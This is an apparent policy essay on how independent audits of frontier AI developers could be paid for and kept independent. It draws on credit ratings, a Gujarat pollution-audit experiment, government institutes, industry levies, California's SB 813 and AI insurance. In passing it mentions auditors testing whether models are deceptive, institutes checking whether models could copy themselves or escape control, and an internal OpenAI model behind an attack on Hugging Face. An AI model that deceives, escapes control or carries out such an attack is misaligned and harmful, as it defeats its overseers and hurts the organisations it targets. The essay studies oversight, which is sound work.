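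Credit ratings show how badly a market can go wrong when companies pay for their own assessments. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings they used. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank selling a mortgage-backed bond could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the ones it liked. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top grade in 2006. Biased incentives were partly to blame, but the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency that charged investors might have made the same mistake. However, an agency that corrected its models first would have lost business to the others.

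### The Gujarat experiment

The history of credit ratings can't show how much of the error came from who paid, because nobody ran the market under both payment arrangements at the same time. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this with pollution audits in western India and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

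Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to buy a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditor measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water and reported the readings to the state's environmental regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists worked with the regulator to assign 233 plants at random to a new system, while the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one.

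| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed | A fixed amount, meant to cover proper measurements |
| Re-checks of readings | Not a regular part of the system | Independent engineers measured again at a random sample of plants |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

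The economists also had engineers take their own measurements at plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. This means that auditors wrongly reported at least half of all the plants as complying. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen the numbers to suit the client.

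Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If the readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could order a plant to close.

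The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if auditors had still expected nobody to check their readings. Game models of auditing support this, since in them a flat fee alone does not make a diligent auditor better off than a lax one. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

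### Which parts could work for AI

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to organise for a handful of companies. Each could pay $1 million a year into a pool, and an administrator could draw each company's auditor from a list. But the list would be short, because only a few organisations can test whether a model is deceptive, and some of those would have to withdraw because they hold shares in the company or have friends there. Auditors also learn where to look when they return to the same company, and a new draw every year would waste that knowledge. The administrator could instead assign each auditor for two or three years.

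A fixed fee suits AI audits less well because the amount of work is harder to predict. Gujarat's auditors took much the same measurements at every plant, but the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. A fixed daily rate would work better, provided that the pool, not the company, decided whether to pay for more days.

Re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and cheaply measure the same substance against a numerical legal limit, which left little to argue about. An AI company may have replaced the model by the time a second team arrives, and that team would need the same access, security precautions and computing as the first. The law also sets no limit on how deceptive a model may be, so two competent teams could honestly disagree about the same evidence.

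Some parts of an AI audit are easier to recheck than others. A company could keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the automated tests. If the original tests used $400,000 in computing, repeating 5% of them would cost about $20,000. The second team could also trace a random sample of the auditor's factual claims back to the evidence. These checks could not settle whether the company takes safety seriously enough, because that is a matter of judgment.

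Even an honest AI audit would not have a regulator behind it, as Gujarat's effective audits did. The accord sends the auditors' reports to a committee of the company's own board. The board might act on them, particularly if it feared lawsuits or embarrassment. But in Gujarat the biggest improvements came from plants that risked severe penalties, and the accord includes no such penalties.

### Assurance levels and independence rules

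*Frontier AI Auditing*, the long paper by Brundage and colleagues, tackles narrow scope by attaching a level to each audit, so that readers know how much confidence it deserves. These are its four levels, with the paper's cost estimates:

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Starting point for all frontier developers |
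| 2 | Sees more private information, trusts company statements less and looks at the whole company | $1 million or more | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted and examines all the relevant systems and procedures | Several million dollars a year | Research and early trials |
| 4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Several million dollars a year | Research, with trials later |

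Current audits reach the first level at best. Accurately labeling an audit as first-level would stop a company from presenting it as proof that all its practices are safe. The accord doesn't require a particular level, so a company could choose the cheapest.

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for the auditors themselves:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
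- People moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
- Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of confirming the company's.

Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Their boards would receive the full report, while the public might get a shorter or redacted one.

These rules would limit the company's influence, but an auditor could follow all of them and still depend on its client for next year's income. The paper says that alternatives to having the audited company pay need urgent study. A rule against shopping around for an auditor is also hard to enforce, because a company can learn a good deal about an auditor's opinions from its publications and from informal conversations.

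The paper therefore also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would serve some of the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat, as long as it looked at the evidence and not just the auditors' paperwork.

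The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has tried to set standards without waiting for a government. Its AEF-1 standard sets out the minimum access, independence and transparency for any third-party evaluation. Its open letter adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company.

OpenAI's pilot would probably not meet all of the letter's conditions. Apollo Research has to omit conversations that OpenAI won't confirm, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Goodfire's main job is to help the company it is assessing, which may be the kind of outside business the letter rules out. The letter's rule on payment also has a gap, because even if the fee is fixed, the company's decision to rehire the auditor may depend on the findings.

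Bak-Coleman questions whether the forum's members are independent enough to write such rules, noting that the same names recur among them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations for its pilot. Their shared connection to Dattani is a reason not to count their reports as two entirely separate opinions, though it doesn't show that they will reach the same conclusions.

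### What companies would pay

The fee estimates in Brundage and colleagues' paper are guesses, not prices from signed contracts. Some of its authors, such as those at Apollo Research and UL Solutions, may one day sell such audits.

The Apollo pilot allows a rough check of the paper's estimate for a first-level audit. Six people working 20 days a month for four months would work 480 days. At the $1,500 a day used earlier for investigators' time, that would cost $720,000, excluding computing. This is more than the paper's estimate, even though the pilot covered only one kind of risk at one company. The paper's figure may therefore be too low for an audit with people working inside the company, although a first-level audit would not normally last four months.

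The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of verifying a high-risk AI system much lower, at €3,000 to €7,500. That estimate was for ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications, with an average price of about €170,000, so it doesn't indicate what auditing a frontier developer would cost.

If all six signatories of the accord bought first-level audits once a year, they would pay a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Second-level audits would cost them at least $6 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend only 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so for large developers the fee is a much smaller worry than delays and leaked secrets. For the evaluators, $6 million a year would be a large sum, nearly three quarters of what METR spent in 2024. Organisations that accepted it could grow quickly but might come to depend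 on a few clients.

Desai warns that if audits cost too much for smaller developers, parts of the market will go unaudited. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on a $1 million audit. She suggests matching the requirements to the risk, which would spare most start-ups because few of them build frontier models.

### The case for letting companies choose

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the companies understand their products best. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. A developer that knows its own problems may also choose an assessor who can solve them. Even if the public sees only part of Goodfire's findings, they could make OpenAI's models safer.

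Company-chosen audits can also start quickly. OpenAI announced its assessors seven weeks after signing the accord, while Congress had reached no agreement on AI legislation. A law could take years to pass, and the regulator would then have to hire from the same small pool of experts. Until then, a company that doesn't choose its own auditor may not be audited.

Secrecy is another reason to give companies a say in who audits them. OpenAI's assessors will see unreleased models, source code and training data, and a careless or dishonest assessor could do serious damage. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They have the expertise, but Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because competition is so fierce.

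These arguments show that companies should help their auditors, but they don't justify letting companies choose those auditors. Knowing a model well doesn't make its developer a fair judge of who should criticise it. Curi notes that some existing evaluations grew out of marketing. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many still concentrate on performance and often leave out, for example, how frequently a model introduces security flaws into software. Booz Allen sells evaluations, but the gap he describes is what one would expect if companies decide which tests to pay for. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI welcomed the companies' voluntary measures but told Curi that oversight could not rely on their goodwill alone.

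A company could have some protection for its secrets without a free choice of auditor. For instance, it could be allowed to strike one name from a list of five, with the auditor then picked at random from the other four. In the earlier example, each of five auditors had a 60% chance of calling a weakness serious. If the company knew their opinions and struck an auditor who would call the weakness serious whenever there was one, the chance of a critical report would fall from 60% to about 50%. With a free choice, it would fall to 8%.

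## Government institutes and industry levies

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A government could prevent this, because it can raise money without the developer's consent and require the developer to cooperate. So far governments have mostly used the power to raise money. Taxpayers fund institutes that test frontier models, but outside the European Union the companies largely decide what those institutes may see.

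### The UK AI Security Institute

The main example of a government institute is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, a little less than £1 per British resident. At $1.30 to the pound, that funding is about $86 million, ten times what METR spent in 2024.

The institute tests leading models before and after release. It studies how much they help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, whether they behave as their developers intend, and whether they could copy themselves or escape control. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It can run open-weight models on those computers, but closed models normally run on machines their developers control, so the institute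 needs the developers' help to test them, as METR does.

In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million but did not say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the annual budget to £96 million if spread over four years, or to £126 million if spread over two.

### What the institute cannot compel

The institute has no legal power over developers. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety. If the institute concluded that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the developer thought its safeguards were good enough,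 the institute could warn ministers. However, the MPs found that ministers lack the power to restrict or halt a release.

Politicians have known about this weakness for years. Developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to let the institute test models before release. The following year, Computer Weekly reported that another committee of MPs was worried by news reports that the institute could not get some of these models. The next government accepted that Britain needed AI legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, though the stated aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration.

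Ministers later sounded less keen on a regulator. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a minister was asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. An April 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's role as building evidence and informing government decisions. In November the MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

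The institute does have influence, because the prime minister listens to it. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Andy Burnham a letter, which he quoted to MPs and published the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. The institute warned, with great uncertainty, that unless something changes, AI may improve faster than people learn to supervise and control it. Burnham then proposed four principles for international rules, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Few nonprofits could get a prime minister to respond within a day, but the principles do not yet bind any company.

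### American and European powers

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST. It also depends on agreements with developers, who give it versions of their models with the safeguards removed so that its staff can see what the models can do. CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Its parent, the Commerce Department, can pressure companies in other ways, such as through export controls, but those powers were not intended for routine safety testing.

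NIST has also opened a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen. Participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. NIST warned that the first results cover too few tasks to predict how a model will perform in general, and that publishing a result does not amount to government approval.

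The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for extensive access, including to source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum fine per violation under California's SB 53.

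A panel of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, supports the office. They can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can start an inquiry, in which the Commission asks the developer for information, may discuss the problem with it, and can then order an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand particular information, but cannot itself order an evaluation or impose a fine.

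These powers have limits too. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the Commission may inspect an unreleased internal model like the OpenAI one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission also needs engineers who can understand the source code and other material it obtains.

### How many people a public auditor needs

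In the 2024 study *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues tried to estimate the staff required and compared auditing in nine areas, including aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, and a few companies dominate the market. Private auditors do more when there are many products to check and the tests are standard.

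Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check a company's governance and most of its security under public supervision. Under this division of labour, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff.

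The number is so high because the study assumed that examining a single threat could take up to 12 auditors. An agency examining six developers for four threats each at the same time would need up to 288 people. Stein and colleagues called their figures rough first approximations. They also compared how industries are audited now but didn't measure how well those audits work, so the comparison can't prove that AI would be safer with the same arrangement.

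The estimate is also out of date because it assumed that the American generative AI industry had $25 billion in annual revenue. Scaling that to $100 billion would quadruple the staff, but the study warns that revenue may not track the need for audits. The number of developers to audit could stay at six even if their revenue quadrupled. Hiring is the more immediate difficulty, because a single agency of the size Stein and colleagues had in mind could absorb most of the field's existing staff.

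Governments can instead pay for some checks and carry out others. *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, published in 2024 by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, called for federal support for independent auditors, such as computing, datasets and research funding, and for enough expertise inside government to provide a backstop. The British institute already does some of this through its grants.

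### Ministers, pay and secrecy

The main argument for taxpayer funding is that everyone benefits from a safer industry, so everyone should contribute. Taxes solve the free-riding problem within a country, because nobody can opt out, but not between countries. British taxpayers pay for tests of mostly American models, and people everywhere benefit if a developer fixes what the tests find. Another government could therefore cut its own institute and rely on the British one.

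The main argument against government funding is that the ministers who pay for scrutiny also want investment, jobs and technology from the companies under scrutiny. In October 2026, Britain's Treasury announced £120 million for the institute and a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will look for biological threats and will not check on the companies. But a government that expects two developers to contribute up to twice as much to the lab as it does has something to lose by quarrelling with them. No evidence has emerged that the credits have influenced the institute's tests.

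People can have divided loyalties as well. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. The same conflict could arise at a body that tests models for the government, which ARIA does not.

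American agencies face more direct political control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the renegotiation of CAISI's agreements with developers. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its own agency, but developers may lobby the official who sets them.

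Public bodies struggle to keep senior staff as well. In June 2026 the British institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. By October he had co-founded another organisation, Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). He may have left for reasons unrelated to money. Still, a government institute would find it hard to match the shares a developer can offer, and voters may object to paying a civil servant several times the prime minister's salary.

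The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that another senior figure, Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, would be both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her two roles give the institute's findings a direct route to policymakers, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the institute is criticising government policy or helping to write it.

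Secrecy makes all of this difficult to check. An institute may have to withhold a test that shows how to make a weapon, and developers that cooperate voluntarily can ask it to protect their commercial secrets too. Parliament could examine such work in private, but only if it can arrange a meeting. In a letter dated September 7, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request it made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though the institute's director did give evidence in October. Ministers will sometimes release an alarming assessment, as the publication of the letter to Burnham shows. But that letter was about the whole industry, and a report that embarrassed a single large investor would test that willingness more.

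### Putting the companies' money in a pool

Governments could keep the legal powers and make the industry pay for monitoring. Two recent proposals aim to separate companies' payments from the choice of evaluator, as the central pool did for pollution audits in Gujarat.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. A company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. The nonprofit would also punish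 companies that retaliated against assessors, who would have a protected way to report interference.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler explosion killed a worker at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary action, but the businessmen had a strong reason to pay for inspections because they owned boilers and an explosion would have destroyed their own property. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who have no connection with its developer.

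The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, supervise them, and assign them to audits so that developers could not choose their own auditors. Developers that joined would pay a fee. Accreditation would give the clearinghouse official authority to exclude bad auditors, which the fund would have to create for itself.

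Both proposals are voluntary, which makes them vulnerable to free-riding. Suppose six developers split a $120 million budget equally, at $20 million each. If one leaves, the others pay $24 million each, and if three leave, the rest pay $40 million each. Each departure gives the remaining developers a stronger reason to leave. Charging a fixed percentage would keep their bills from rising, but the budget would shrink with each departure. A levy in the strict sense is compulsory, so it would prevent both problems.

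| | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the standard | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Leading developers, with some donations | The fund | The fund, with advice from industry, academics and nonprofits | Yes |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Developers that join | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through accreditation | Yes |
| PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers | The company picks its auditor, and the PCAOB picks which audits to inspect | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | No |
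| FDA drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA uses its own reviewers | The FDA, under laws passed by Congress | Only by not selling the drug |

### Regulators that already run on fees

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Most of it came from a compulsory fee on companies with shares listed in the United States. Each company pays in proportion to its market value, though those worth less than $75 million generally pay nothing.

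The fee funds the PCAOB, which inspects a selection of accountants' work, but companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit them. This would be the cheapest levy to copy for AI, but it would leave the problem of developers paying their own auditors and rely on inspectors to catch lenient ones. The two AI proposals would go further by taking the choice of evaluator away from developers.

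Fee income hasn't kept politics out of the PCAOB. The SEC appoints its board members and approves its budget, and in 2021 it dismissed the PCAOB's chairman. The fee hasn't prevented the industry from gaining influence either, because it doesn't stop PCAOB employees from moving to the firms they inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and used information leaked through them about which of its audits the board was going to inspect. It paid $50 million to settle the resulting case in 2019.

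The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovers much of the cost of reviewing drugs from the companies that make them. Since 1992, companies have paid annual charges and a fee for each application, now more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data. Fees cover about two thirds of the cost of the human drug programme. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and typical review times fell from more than two years to about one. AI developers that worry about audits delaying a release might therefore support a levy out of self-interest.

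A drawback of the fees is that the FDA has to bargain regularly with the drug companies that pay them. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the two sides negotiate targets, including how quickly the FDA must make decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the harm came from the deadlines that companies had obtained in return for paying. A levy on AI developers could avoid this harm if the speed of audits were not negotiable.

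### What 0.1% would buy

Suppose AI developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year and paid a levy of 0.1%. That would raise $100 million. A year's budget could look like this, using the cost estimates from earlier cases:

- Six audits at the third of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, at $5 million each, would cost $30 million.
- A permanent staff of 100, at $330,000 each including overheads, would cost $33 million.
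- Computing for 20 investigations the size of the Hugging Face one, at $400,000 each, would cost $8 million.
- The remaining $29 million could pay for secure facilities, re-checks and a reserve.

The third level is very difficult today, so the fund couldn't spend all the money well in its first year. Second-level audits of six developers at $1 million each would cost only $6 million, which a levy of 0.006% would cover. Legislators could start with a low rate and raise it as the supply of auditors grew.

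The reserve matters because the levy's income would rise and fall with the industry's revenue. If that revenue halved, the levy would raise $50 million, $21 million less than the first three items cost. One year's unspent $29 million would cover that gap for about 16 months. Without the reserve, the pool would have to cut audits just as struggling developers were looking for savings.

A levy on revenue could also miss a developer that has raised billions from investors and built a dangerous model but has not sold anything yet. Koivula and Tlaie's charge on capital spending would apply if the developer bought its own chips, but normally not if it rented them from a cloud provider, because the rent would count as an operating cost. A charge on all spending on AI computing, whether bought or rented, would be harder to avoid, but the regulator would have to inspect the companies' records.

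A levy would raise less in a country with few developers. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee members note that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, largely beyond Britain's reach. If British customers accounted for $4 billion of the $100 billion, a 0.1% levy on sales in Britain would raise $4 million. The rate would have to exceed 2% to replace the institute's existing budget. Britain could charge that much, but companies might respond by offering fewer products there.

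### Capture, small firms and customers

A levy gives its largest contributors a reason to expect influence. If two developers earned 80% of the industry's revenue, they would supply $80 million of the $100 million. They could threaten to close a voluntary pool by withdrawing their money. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but they could still lobby for a lower rate or a friendlier administrator. Setting the rate in law for several years would help limit their influence, as would excluding contributors' employees from decisions about who audits whom. Koivula and Tlaie would let industry representatives advise the fund's administrator. That is sensible for technical questions such as security, but risky if the same people advise on who qualifies as an assessor.

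Steady income could also make auditors complacent, and Bova and colleagues' model suggests that a flat payment would not make them diligent. A pool would have to re-check some of their work and stop hiring auditors who miss serious problems. It could do this more easily than a developer, which has little reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient.

The burden on small firms depends on how the levy is calculated. If 20 developers split $100 million equally, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would owe its entire revenue. At 0.1% of revenue, it would owe $5,000. Lawmakers could exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold SB 53 uses for a large developer, and lose little of the levy's revenue. Ten companies with $400 million in revenue each would contribute only $4 million in total at that rate. The exemption should cover the fee but not the audit, since a small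 company can still build a dangerous model.

Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If they passed on all of it, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents, and a business that spent $1 million a year on AI would pay another $1,000. These increases are too small to drive many customers away. Customers would be helping to protect many people who never use the product, but they would also be covering part of a cost that their own use creates. Complying with the audits could cost more than the levy, because engineers would have to answer questions and some releases might be delayed, and developers could pass on those costs too.

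## State-certified verifiers, insurers and customers

Instead of charging every developer a levy, legislators can let developers decide whether to buy an audit, and try to make a trustworthy one worth buying. California took this route with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The state will certify independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one, so the money must come from developers who expect something in return, such as cheaper insurance or more customers.

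### What SB 813 provides

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets almost any kind of auditor apply, including individuals, universities, nonprofits and corporations. California's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria and must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, have qualified staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control.

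The law lets the company pay its own verifier at "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state charge verifiers fees to cover its costs. The final text doesn't mention such fees, so taxpayers will presumably pay for the certification system.

A verifier can also lose its certification. The grounds the agency must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, doubts about competence and lapses in cybersecurity. The theft of METR's API key might have counted as such a lapse.

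The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write these rules, and the law sets no date for certifying anyone. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls comply with California law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

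A company gains little directly from hiring a certified verifier. The state must announce that it isn't endorsing any AI system. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they found at any company. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a verifier's examination of that system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could help a careful developer defend itself, but the injured person's lawyers could also ask for the verifier's report and look for warnings that the developer ignored. A developer that suspects it has a problem may therefore prefer not to hire a verifier.

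### The liability shield that disappeared

The original bill, from March 2025, offered developers much more. Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence against a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that the defence would also protect businesses that used the AI. In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

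Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. It argued that the shield would give companies a reason to submit to stricter standards. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said certification would not eliminate risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, and that if the standards were poor, the shield would deprive injured people of compensation without making them safer.

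In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield to a "rebuttable presumption". Courts would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care until evidence showed otherwise. The bill stalled that year, and the January 2026 version dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade group, that the new version "lacks clear incentives". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that introduced the present wording about relevant evidence.

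To see how much of the incentive disappeared, suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in injuries and damage, and a 50% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. It would pay an average of $2.5 million a year. The chances of losing shown in the table are assumptions.

| Version | Effect in court | Chance of losing | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | 0% | $2.5 million |
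| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | 35% | $750,000 |
| January 2026 | None | 50% | $0 |
| Final law | Relevant but not conclusive evidence | 45% | $250,000 |

Only the complete defence would save enough to cover a $2 million audit, and that saving would come from compensation no longer paid to people the AI injured. Without a shield, they suffer an average of $5 million of harm a year and recover half of it. With a complete defence they would recover nothing, so they would be worse off unless certification at least halved the harm.

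### Insurance with an audit attached

A developer that remains liable has a reason to buy insurance, and its insurer then has a reason to assess how careful it is. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with such assessments. One of its founders is Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member whose several roles Bak-Coleman questioned.

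AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents that companies sell to businesses or use themselves. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside firm audits the company each year, and at least once a quarter testers try to make the agent fail. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC approved. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. AIUC's premiums and its auditors' fees are not generally public, so outsiders can't tell how much a good audit lowers the premium.

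The standard addresses business customers' main worries, such as an agent that leaks data or invents a refund policy. It also includes some safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. But the company seeking the certificate has often built its agent on another developer's frontier model, and an audit of the agent would not normally reveal how well that developer supervises its unreleased models.

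Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can refuse to cover a whole type of risk as well as individual applicants such as the Midas Project, which they had already turned away.

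Insurers are cautious partly because many businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, they average $10 million a year and almost never exceed $20 million. But if a flaw in a shared model leads every customer to claim at once, the insurer owes $1 billion. An audit can make this less likely, but excluding such claims from coverage removes the insurer's risk without the cost of an investigation.

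Exclusions can nevertheless create business for insurers that audit. A company whose ordinary policy no longer covers AI has to buy special cover or carry the risk itself, and the insurer selling that cover can require an audit first.

### When a $2 million audit pays for itself

Suppose a developer has insurance that covers losses up to $300 million. The insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount, and that a $2 million audit would reduce this to 1.5%. The audit would then save the insurer $1.5 million a year on average (0.5% of $300 million). If the developer paid for the audit, it would be $500,000 worse off even if the insurer passed on all of the savings as a discount.

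A customer could make up the difference. If the audit also won the developer a contract that brought in $4 million in revenue and $1 million in profit, the developer would finish $500,000 ahead. The same report can satisfy many customers, as SOC 2 reports do for software suppliers. Suppliers buy these yearly reports, in which an accounting firm examines controls such as those protecting customers' data, because large customers ask for them and one report saves answering each customer separately.

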